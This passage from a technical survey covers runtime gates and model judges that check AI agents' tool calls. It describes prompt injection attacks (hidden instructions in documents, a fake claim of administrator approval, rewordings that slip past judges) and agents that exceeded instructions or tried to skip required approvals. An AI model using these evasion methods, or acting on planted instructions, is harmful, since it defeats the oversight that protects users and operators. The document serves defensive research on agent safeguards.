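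The gate has to intercept actions outside the planner. If it relied on the model to report its own actions, a model under an attacker's influence could leave some out.

The automaton should also treat a call and its result as separate events. Suppose the model calls `disinfect` and the gate allows it, but the spray tank is empty. The robot is still contaminated, so the automaton should return to "clean" only when a result event reports that the cleaning worked.

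### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give rule authors a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. This rule makes an agent ask its user before it sends money outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the surroundings (such as a car's sensors detecting a pedestrian) or the end of the task. When it occurs, the gate checks the conditions and applies the response if they all hold. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

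Each condition is an ordinary program function, so a rule is only as accurate as the functions that check its conditions. In the tests with a simulated household robot, one rule allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

With rules, this robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% of the tasks in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules also kept simulated cars within the law in all eight driving scenarios where they would otherwise have broken it or become stuck.

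The results for a coding agent are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%, whereas the researchers report over 90%. The higher figure is consistent with the data if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let those run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test sets, so the results provide little evidence of how well such rules catch dangers that their author has not anticipated.

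### What the 95.56% figure measures

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write the rules. According to their abstract, o1's rules for the household robot had a precision of 95.56% (the share of blocked actions that deserved blocking) and a recall, or coverage, of 70.96% (the share of dangerous actions that the rules block).

The body of the paper defines the 95.56% differently, as coverage, meaning the share of unseen risky tasks that the rules stopped. The figure fits this definition, because o1 saw 25 of the 250 risky tasks as examples, leaving 225, and 215 out of 225 is 95.56%.

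The 70.96% is probably the precision. Wang and colleagues say they could calculate it because the test set also contains safe tasks, which affect precision but not recall. The precision would be 70.96% if the rules blocked 303 tasks, of which 215 were dangerous and 88 were safe. The paper doesn't give these counts, but it describes a rule that would block safe tasks. The guideline was to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, but o1 banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

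The machine-written rules were weaker elsewhere. They caught 87.26% of the unseen risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. One machine-written rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

### FORGE: rules about what influenced an action

AgentSpec's conditions can read an agent's history, but the rule author has to write the code that searches it. FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built to enforce their Datalog rules, stores the history as an event graph that rules can query directly. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second.

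Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and e-mail the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document and a confidential file, then proposes an e-mail to an outside address. Before the e-mail is sent, FORGE traces the edges back from it to both the untrusted document and the confidential file. The e-mail is therefore both "tainted" and "secret", so the rule against leaks blocks it. The rule would have allowed the same e-mail if the agent had read only the supplier's document.

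Unlike a plain list of events, a graph also handles several agents working at once. If one agent reads a malicious page a second before another sends an e-mail, the page could have affected the e-mail only if something passed from the first agent to the second.

FORGE can't observe which parts of the input a language model used, so it links each output to the whole input. Once an agent has read an untrusted page, FORGE treats everything the agent writes from that conversation as tainted. This prevents missed links but causes some unnecessary refusals.

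Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in four settings. The agents without FORGE relied on prompts alone. In the AgentDojo test, this meant repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Secret documents sent to an attacker, 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Unapproved queries to a drug database, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
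| Airline service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The airline gain came from a minority of cases. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 tasks with three models, and FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 task-model combinations. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, enough to account for the whole average gain. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Reddy and colleagues found a similar rise for the same model with four hand-written gates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

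In the drug-database test, agents needed a supervisor's approval before each new session of queries. FORGE blocked 40 attempts to skip this step. The agents then obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 final answers were correct. The retries raised the average time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds. In the airline tests, the checks took a median of less than one millisecond.

On AgentDojo, the set of short office tasks also used to test Sapien, the policy in the table prevented the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks. That policy checks whether the user asked for an action and where its arguments came from. A stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. The agent in this test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

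FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE intercepts the tool calls of several agent frameworks and the web requests of two common programming libraries. It cannot control actions sent any other way.

### Four lawful steps to a violation

Kekatos and colleagues study violations that consist of several harmless calls. In their main case, an agent helps a military medical unit organise evacuations in a simulator. It reads requests, chooses landing zones, plans routes and handles casualty records. One of its standing rules is that an aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

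1. It requests the protective marking for an aircraft, and the request succeeds.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the cargo list. The category still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

A marked aircraft that carries ammunition across the line misuses the protective emblem, although a marked aircraft may cross without ammunition and an unmarked one may carry it. To refuse the fourth call, the gate has to keep a record that the marking is still in force and check the aircraft's destination and the description of its load. It refuses the crossing on these observable facts alone because it cannot establish intent, on which the more serious offence of perfidy depends.

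### Trying the call on a copy of the world

The gate keeps a model of the simulated world, including routes, landing zones, approvals and the location of every record. When the agent proposes a call, the gate applies it to a copy of this model and checks the result. If the call passes, the gate commits it to the simulated world. Otherwise it discards the change, and the mission continues as if the agent had never made the call. Kekatos and colleagues call this component a shield, but this report calls it a gate because it checks only one call ahead.

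Three programs check the result:

- The spatial check searches a graph of places. Some places are physical, with distances in kilometres, and others are computers, with distances that count how many security boundaries a record would cross. In one example, landing zones must be at least four kilometres from an enemy weapon. A zone three kilometres away fails, while a zone 2.5 kilometres away passes because terrain shields it.
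- The temporal check covers approvals and time limits. Approval to share one casualty's record does not cover another casualty, and an aircraft may take off for an urgent casualty only within an hour of the report.
- The textual check looks for official markings and for words from a fixed list, such as terms for weapons or personal details.

The spatial check can act before any record moves. If the agent tries to open a data channel that would let a casualty record reach a forbidden computer, the gate blocks it. A formula written for the original network would miss this, because the new channel changes which computers a record can reach.

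One call can change several facts at once, and the gate has to give them all the same timestamp. If a program counts each event as a step, recording the facts one after another would make a single call take up several steps and distort every time limit.

### Four verdicts

Each check returns one of four verdicts, from mildest to most severe: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the verdict relies on the word list, whose error rate nobody has measured. The combined verdict is the most severe one returned by the three checks. For example, if the spatial and temporal checks return "satisfied" and the textual check returns "presumably violated", the combined verdict is "presumably violated".

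The operator chooses how the gate handles that result. By default, the gate blocks only definite violations and passes presumed ones to a person. It blocks both under the precautionary setting.

Kekatos and colleagues treat the medical aircraft's crossing of the line as a guard, a condition that switches the ammunition rule on. Until the aircraft crosses, the rule counts as satisfied. If the spatial check instead reported every crossing as a violation, the gate would refuse every lawful flight across the line, because it takes the most severe verdict. Each refusal lists the checks that failed and the guard that activated the rule, so the operator can judge whether it was justified.

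### How much each check contributes

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless missions for the evacuation agent, then nine of each for an agent that plans supply convoys. An attack succeeds if the forbidden outcome occurs despite the gate.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless missions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
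| Spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| Temporal and textual | 44% | 0% |
| Spatial and textual | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default setting | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0% | 0% |
| Rules for single calls, no memory | 67% | 33% |

The 11% is one attack that the gate referred to a person instead of refusing. The figures are identical for both agents because the researchers modelled each convoy attack on an evacuation attack. The convoy results therefore show that the design also works on another task, but they do not double the evidence.

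The textual check also labels confidential records for the spatial and temporal checks. To separate this role from the textual check's own screening, Kekatos and colleagues gave the other two checks the correct labels directly. A third of the attacks still succeeded. In one, the agent wrote a supposedly anonymous summary that still identified the casualty. Nobody could have labeled that summary in advance, because the agent had not written it yet. In a smaller test with an agent that handles civilian personal data, labels alone were enough to stop all five attacks.

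The last row of the table represents an AgentSpec-style gate that the researchers wrote themselves, without memory. AgentSpec's conditions can depend on the history, so the row measures how much worse a gate does when it ignores the history, not how well AgentSpec performs.

A perfect score on only nine attacks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 scenarios for each agent by varying distances, delays, approvals and the number of harmless calls in between. The full gate missed no attacks and refused no harmless missions, which puts the likely upper limits on the true rates of these errors at 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively. The best pair of checks missed 27.7% of the attacks. However, all the scenarios came from seven kinds of attack the researchers had already thought of.

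The generated scenarios also exposed a bug. The gate used the wrong key to look up approvals for opening a data channel, so it refused all 33 missions that had a valid approval. The hand-written attack on this rule contained no approval, so the gate had refused it correctly despite the bug.

### A comparison with an independent engine

A gate can also fail because its program doesn't implement its formulas correctly. To test for this, Kekatos and colleagues also ran the temporal rules on MonPoly, an established program for checking timed rules on recorded events. Both programs reported violations at the same six of the 32 time points in the 18 evacuation traces.

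A second program, DejaVu, received the rules without their time limits. It found five of the six violations and, as expected, missed only the late take-off, because that flight's only fault was its timing.

The agreement covers only the temporal rules and doesn't show that they are the right rules. The spatial and textual checks exist only in the researchers' own version. The whole gate took about five microseconds per event, not counting planning time.

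### Does the mission still succeed?

In the largest experiment, a simple program acted as the planner for 400 episodes. It had to choose a facility for an urgent casualty and deliver the casualty's record there. It always tried the fastest facility first and had no information about the rules for sharing records. After a refusal for the wrong place, it tried the next facility, and after a refusal for a missing approval, it requested one and tried again. The researchers varied four conditions at random:

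- whether the fastest facility was forbidden,
- whether any permitted facility was within reach,
- whether approval already existed,
- whether the record contained protected health information.

| Outcome | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Episodes with a delivery | 100% | 85.0% |

The gate refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of these (80.5%), the planner then made a permitted delivery, typically after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. It gave up in the other 60.

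Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 60 failures to the lack of a permitted facility. If so, the planner recovered whenever recovery was possible, and the 80.5% mainly reflects how often the researchers made the mission impossible. They do not explain why only 60 of the 79 episodes with no permitted route failed. Most likely, the records in the other 19 contained no protected information, so the planner could send them anywhere.

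Unlike a language model, this planner also had the right reaction to each reason for refusal built in. In a small trial with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, the researchers ran 12 episodes in each of four conditions. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached the forbidden state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, it reached that state in one episode without the gate and in none with it. Zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

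The gate also blocked harmless work in this trial, stopping an average of 4.6 calls per episode without an attack, compared with 2.4 under attack. Kekatos and colleagues do not give a recovery rate for this model, so the 80.5% should not be used as one.

Late in the study, the researchers audited the gate and found that some tools could place records without passing through the spatial check. They closed these gaps and added a coverage test, which tries each such tool with a forbidden destination and fails unless the gate refuses. They also changed the gate to check the event's actor field and accept an approval only if someone other than the agent issued it. They then repeated all the measurements.

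The researchers tested the gate only on attacks they had designed against their own rules. An attacker can get past the word list by rephrasing. The distances and time limits are adjustable settings, not validated military standards.

### After a refusal

The simplest response to a forbidden action is to stop the task. This is safe for software that does nothing once it halts, but less safe for the courier, which uses power while it waits, or for a car on a motorway.

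The layer can instead substitute another action. AgentSpec's hand-written collision rule does this by changing the car's driving settings when another vehicle comes within ten metres. Substitution works even if feedback doesn't change the planner's output, but someone has to choose a suitable replacement in advance.

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes that the layer choose from several options. The user submits a goal, the system collects possible ways to reach it, and the layer removes the forbidden ones and ranks the rest. Chernov tested this on ten published rules for cloud computing, each with one compliant and one non-compliant configuration. The layer chose the compliant one in all 20 trials, whichever came first. A gate that received only the non-compliant configuration would have to refuse it and wait for another proposal. The test shows that a choice of options can save a round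 of planning, but it does not show that the layer ranks options well, because each trial had only one permitted option.

Asking a person suits rules that need judgement, such as whether an unusual payment is legitimate. In AgentSpec, the action goes ahead if the user approves, so the rule protects only if the user checks carefully. That can be hard to sustain when many actions are flagged. The rules for the coding agent flagged 333 of 422 attempts, and a person would have had to inspect each flagged attempt. The situation may also change while the gate waits for an answer, so the gate should check the rules again before it commits the action.

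Finally, the gate can return the reason and let the planner try again, as FORGE does. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, use this approach for whole plans. Their system writes plans for simulated air missions, in which bombers attack a target while fighters protect them. A program called the validator then checks each plan against limits on resources, timing and the order of actions. If plan P⁽ʳ⁾ fails, the validator extracts the violations e⁽ʳ⁾, and the planner Φ produces a new version:

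P⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = Φ(P⁽ʳ⁾, e⁽ʳ⁾).

If a plan has an aircraft fire six missiles when it carries only four, for example, the planner can correct that action and keep the rest. The checking and correction happen before the simulated mission begins, so a failed plan wastes only computing time. A gate that blocks an action during the mission cannot undo the actions already taken.

The full planning system succeeded in 86% of its test missions, compared with 72% for a language model that wrote the plan in one step. It is unclear how much of this gain came from repair, because Huang, Hu and colleagues did not test a version that lacked only the validator. They tested versions without the route finder, the analyst or the planner.

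Detailed reasons could also help an attacker find a way around the rules. Kekatos and colleagues tested this and found no effect, though their sample was too small to rule one out. In the RoboGuard tests, attackers who could see the generated rules succeeded slightly more often than those who could not.

### When repair cannot succeed

Repair is impossible if no compliant action is left. If the courier is four steps from the dock with three units of battery, no explanation will help the planner find a way back. The 60 failed deliveries had no compliant action left, so refusing was the correct outcome.

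Because a gate can only refuse actions, enforcing a deadline can prevent the action the deadline was meant to speed up. Kekatos and colleagues' gate blocks takeoff for an urgent casualty more than an hour after the casualty is reported. At 61 minutes, no change to the route or the paperwork can make the flight compliant, so the casualty stays on the ground. The system should raise an alarm before such a deadline expires and refer a late flight to a person for a decision.

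The rule itself may also be wrong. Under o1's ban on pouring, a robot that has to water a plant can't succeed however often it revises its plan. In other cases a compliant plan exists but the planner can't carry it out alone, for instance because a nurse has to give approval first.

These cases look alike at the gate, which only receives a series of bad proposals. Three failed attempts do not prove that no compliant plan exists. A search program can sometimes prove that none exists, if the problem has a formal model small enough to search completely. Otherwise the designer has to limit the number of attempts and decide beforehand what the robot does when they run out, such as return to the dock or call a porter. LogicGuard drops a rule against waste at that point, but a safety rule has to stay in force.

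## Rules that depend on a fallible judgement

To enforce Rule C, a gate must check whether the person receiving the medicine is staff. A badge reader, a camera or a language model that reads the conversation can provide this information, but each is sometimes wrong.

Ray's theorem about enforceable policies assumes that predicates are always right. If they can be wrong, the gate still refuses every handover to a person classified as a visitor, but some actual visitors may receive medicine, depending on how often visitors are misclassified. The hospital cares about actual visitors, so the guarantee it gets is statistical rather than logical, and somebody has to measure the error rates.

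### Two violations and 199 mistaken blocks

A judge is the component that supplies such a predicate. It can miss a violation or cause a false block by flagging a compliant action. Suppose a hospital's courier robots propose 10,000 handovers, 50 of which would break Rule C, and the judge misses 4% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant actions.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
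| Violations | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Compliant actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

The judge misses two violations, and 199 of its 247 blocks (81%) are mistaken. Most blocks are mistaken because violations are rare, not because the judge is bad. If 500 of the handovers broke the rule, the same judge would block 670, and only 28% of those blocks would be mistaken.

Misses also add up over repeated attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it catches 20 violating attempts in a row is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. More generally, if a share q of the proposed actions are violations and the judge misses a share β of these, the chance that at least one violation gets through in H actions is

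1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

For 20 ordinary handovers, with q = 0.005, this is only 0.4%. For 20 deliberate violations, with q = 1, it is 56%.

### Why errors are rarely independent

If all 20 attempts come from one visitor in borrowed scrubs, a judge that accepts the disguise once will probably accept it every time. In the extreme case, there is a 96% chance that it catches all 20 attempts and a 4% chance that it misses all 20, so the average number of misses is still 0.8. An attacker who changes the disguise after each refusal can succeed more often than either calculation suggests.

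Using several judges raises the same problem. In Computer Weekly's *Google’s Andi Gutmans on the shift to agent-scale data management*, Google vice-president Andi Gutmans suggests having three agents vote on an action and says that three approvals give "pretty high certainty". If three judges each miss 4% of violations, together they miss only 0.0064% if their errors are independent, but 4% if they all fail on the same cases. The individual error rates don't show where in this range the combined rate falls. Requiring three approvals can also raise false blocks from 2% to as much as 6%.

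Ray tested two judges on attacks reworded to look harmless. The best rewordings raised one judge's miss rate by 45 percentage points and the other's by 64. A single rewording got past both judges in 41% of cases, compared with about 29% if their errors had been independent. The test covered only 34 selected attack goals, so it shows that both judges can miss the same attack but not how often this happens in general.

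### The best trade-off for given information

A judge that blocks more readily misses fewer violations but causes more false blocks. How good this trade-off can be depends on the information the judge receives. Suppose the courier's camera can distinguish only three kinds of recipient:

| What the camera shows | Share of staff | Share of non-staff |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and badge | 80% | 2% |
| Uniform, no badge | 15% | 8% |
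| No uniform | 5% | 90% |

The best policy first blocks the group in which non-staff are most overrepresented. Blocking everyone without a uniform misses 10% of violations and blocks 5% of staff. Also blocking people who have a uniform but no badge reduces missed violations to 2% but increases blocked staff to 20%. A gate can achieve rates between these by blocking a random share of that second group. If it blocks three-quarters of them, it misses 4% of violations and blocks about 16% of staff.

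Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no rule based on the same information can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. A cleverer program or a vote among several programs can't beat this limit if all of them receive only these three categories. A badge reader could, because it provides new information.

New information helps only if the judge uses it. Ray wrote 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call and all the text were identical. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output, which made the call unauthorised. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the rest. A judge with half a billion parameters gave both versions the same score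 in all 123 pairs.

### Calibrating the judge

Most judges return a score, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from examples. The hospital collects n real violations and has the judge score them. To keep the miss rate at or below a target τ, it uses the k-th lowest of these scores as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down.

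With 99 examples and a target of 4%, k is 4. If a new violation resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4%. This argument holds even for a poor judge, but the threshold will then block a lot of legitimate work.

To limit the risk over a run of H actions, Ray divides the permitted risk by H. If the hospital accepts a 10% chance of any violation in 20 handovers, the target for each is 0.5%. With 99 examples, k is then zero, and the gate has to block everything. The hospital would need at least 199 recorded violations before the gate could allow any actions. It can avoid dividing by H if it calibrates on whole recorded runs, but then future runs have to resemble the recorded ones.

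The bound is also an average over the sets of examples that the hospital might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a gate that misses more violations than the bound states. It also requires the violations that occur in use to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that the order of the combined examples carries no information. New uniforms, a different camera, or visitors who learn what the judge looks for could break this condition.

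Ray tried the method on AgentDojo, using 97 user requests as compliant items and 35 attackers' goals as violations. Across 23 judges, the chance of scoring a random violation above a random compliant item ranged from 66% to 86%. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, which is too few for a 5% target on missed violations, so every judge had to block everything. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. The AgentDojo items were hard to judge because they were instructions without the surrounding conversation. On 60 tool calls written for the study, another small model met the 10% target with only 3% false blocks.

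Calibration on ordinary violations also gives little protection against attackers. Ray inserted a short claim into the text that the judges read, stating that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Gemma 2 9B missed 80% of the violations, up from 23%. The changes for the other three judges could have been due to chance, and two of these, both Claude 4.5 models, missed slightly fewer violations than before. A designer can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target only if attacks raise the miss rate by less than the target itself, which is impossible with a target of 0.5% and an increase of 20 points.

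### Blocking changes what comes next

So far, we have assumed that the gate does not affect which actions the planner proposes. In practice, when the gate refuses an action, the planner proposes something else, and the people around the planner may also react.

Suppose two hospitals run the courier without a gate and have identical logs. Each run starts with a request that may break Rule C and ends once the courier has dealt with it. Both hospitals then install a gate. In the first, a person who is refused walks away. In the second, a refusal leads to a new request, which may also break the rule. If the judge can't distinguish good requests from bad ones, a gate that tolerates no violations has to block once per run in the first hospital and twice in the second, so it turns away more staff in the second. The old logs couldn't have revealed this difference because they contain no refusals.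 Ray proves that no method restricted to such logs and the judge's scores on fixed examples can always determine how many staff a gate will turn away.

With a model of how the planner responds, a designer can compute the best gate. It blocks an action if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the weight on preventing violations, w is the cost of blocking a compliant action, and Γ is how much more the rest of the run is expected to cost after a block than after an approval. If a block has no later effects, Γ is zero and only the current action matters.

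In Ray's worked example, the gate may block a proposal and then receives one retry. Every retry gets the same score, but the retry is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal looked dangerous and 2% of the time if it looked harmless. With a 5% limit on the risk of a violation, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

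Ray also tested gates on a real agent, a small Qwen2.5 model from 2024, in 949 AgentDojo episodes containing planted instructions. The judges came from the same model family.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the more permissive gate was not statistically significant across the task groups.

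A second experiment compared the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and five succeeded only when it was on. For the more permissive gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new successes to blocks that sent the agent down a different path. Some may be noise, because the agent's responses were not perfectly repeatable.

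A test on fixed examples can be a poor predictor of how well a model blocks attacks on an agent. In the fixed test, Gemma 2 9B ranked violations above compliant items 81% of the time. When it was used as a gate around the banking agent, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Google's semantic governance policies

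Several companies already sell gates of this kind. Google Cloud's *Overview* of its semantic governance policies, which Google offers as a preview, describes a language model that judges each proposed tool call:

1. An administrator writes rules in plain English, for all of an agent's tools or for one of them. The system does not translate them into a formal language.
2. A gateway intercepts the response of the agent's model before any tool runs.
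3. The judge receives the proposed call, the rules, the list of tools, the user's request and the conversation so far. It checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it follows the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the gateway replaces it with a denial message that includes a reason.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent. One rule restricts unreleased results to company addresses, so the judge allows an e-mail to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete draft files, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

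Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warns in the same article: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends using the policies alongside other controls and reviewing the verdicts in dry run mode first. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, this mode records the judge's verdicts but blocks nothing. People who check those records can estimate how often the judge is wrong about an unguarded agent's calls, but they can't find out how the agent will behave after a denial, because no calls are denied. Ray's result applies here, so a company also needs a trial with enforcement switched on.

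The judge also relies on what the conversation contains. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge denies the first attempt but allows the campaign once the user writes that a named manager has approved it. A user who lied would get the same result. If this judge enforced Rule C, it might allow medicine to be given to anyone who says they are a nurse. A check for a signed approval would not have this weakness.

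### The same judge on different cases

Anthropic uses a model judge in Claude Code, its coding agent. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks tool calls that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic says it was motivated by incidents such as an agent deleting remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the classifier now runs by default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

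gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the first stage of the judge wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full system wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the miss rate on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% for the full system. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate in a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The judge missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 20% of the permitted ones. Both reports are second-hand, and the stress test relied on another Claude model to label the actions, with human checks. Still, the two miss rates need not conflict, because one test used cases from real work and the other used deliberately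 borderline ones. A miss rate describes a judge on a particular set of cases, so a company can't simply adopt the figure from someone else's test.

### When to use a judge

The strongest reason to use a model judge is that some rules cannot be adequately formalized. For example, deleting a branch may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, and the command is the same in both cases. For such rules, the options are an imperfect model judge, a person, or a cruder rule that also blocks legitimate work.

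Other rules, such as a fixed refund limit, need no judgement. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. A fixed limit outside the model blocks the refund whatever the customer writes. A judge might block it too, but its verdict would depend on text the customer controls.

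Google recommends writing rules for its judge with exact limits, such as a maximum refund of $80, because language models handle them better than words like "reasonable". But a rule that compares two numbers is also the easiest kind to enforce with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. In a sample log, the judge used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund. The judge's advantage for such rules is that staff can change them without a programmer.

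Deterministic checks can also be wrong about the world. A badge reader can confirm that a badge belongs to a current employee, but not that the employee is wearing it. Using the badge reader replaces a judgement about a person's appearance with an assumption that people do not lend their badges. That assumption can fail, but the hospital can state it clearly and make it more reliable, for example by requiring a PIN.

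### Combining fixed checks with a judge

Ray recommends using exact checks wherever the predicate is exact and a calibrated judge for the rest. The simplest way to combine them is to let an action through only if both approve. The judge can then add refusals but never overturn one, so its mistakes can't weaken the exact rules. Google likewise describes its semantic policies as an addition to access controls, not a replacement for them. Fixed limits also reduce the harm when the judge wrongly approves an action. In the refund example, a customer who deceives the judge gains at most $149 if refunds can't exceed the value of the order.

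Another design uses fixed rules to decide which actions need a judge. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a component that inspects commands and file edits before they run. Routine operations pass through a fast set of fixed rules. Ambiguous or risky ones go to a language model, which compares them with the user's request and the session so far. The system can then block the command, send feedback to the planner or ask the user. A separate component asks for confirmation before actions with serious consequences outside the sandbox, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool.

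In the error-rate example, such a fast path can greatly reduce false blocks but let slightly more violations through. Suppose a badge reader immediately approves 95% of the 9,950 legitimate handovers, and only the remaining 5% go to the judge. If the judge's error rates stay the same, false blocks fall from 199 to about ten. But if one of the 50 violators has a borrowed badge, that handover skips the judge. The judge still misses about two of the other 49, so about three violations pass instead of two. The judge's error rates may also rise, because the people without a working badge are likely to be the harder cases.

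## How compliance is verified

A supplier that claims to have verified the courier's compliance with Rule B may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This plan obeys the rules | A step-by-step simulation of the plan in a model |
| The constraint layer enforces the rules for every plan | A proof about the layer, or an exhaustive search of a model of it |
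| Every route to an effect passes through the layer | A list of the routes and a test of each one |
| The rules and the world model are right | Review by people who know the work, and measurements of the real system |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, a correct gate for Rule B cannot ensure compliance if a technician's app can drive the robot into the sterile room without going through the gate.

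### Checking one plan

A plan validator takes a planning problem and a finished plan and simulates the plan one action at a time. The best-known validator is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which reads PDDL. VAL checks whether the first action's precondition holds in the starting state, applies the action's effects to get the next state, and repeats this for each later action. A plan is executable if every precondition holds when its action is reached, and valid if the last state also satisfies the goal. The organisers of a planning competition used VAL to check several thousand plans, and Huang and colleagues used it to score the plans that language models wrote under constraints.

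Suppose the courier has one package for the ward, four steps from the dock, and one for the sterile room, two steps from the dock. It leaves with ten units of battery. The planner proposes going to the ward, handing over the first package, going to the sterile room, handing over the second and returning. With Rule B written as a precondition, the validator rejects the third action, going to the sterile room, because the robot is contaminated.

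VAL can also report which condition has to change. In this case, "contaminated" must become false. The planner or a person then chooses the remedy, and VAL does not check what else that remedy might affect. Here, the planner adds a stop at the disinfection bay, three steps from the dock, and VAL runs the new plan.

| Action | Distance from dock | Battery | Contaminated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
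| Start | 0 | 10 | no | – |
| Go to the ward | 4 | 6 | yes | passes |
| Hand over | 4 | 5 | yes | passes |
| Go to the disinfection bay | 3 | 4 | yes | passes |
| Disinfect | 3 | 3 | no | passes |
| Go to the sterile room | 2 | 2 | no | passes |
| Hand over | 2 | 1 | no | passes |
| Go to the dock | 1 | 0 | no | violates Rule A |

The repair for Rule B uses one unit of charge, so the battery now runs out one step from the dock. The plan is valid with eleven units.

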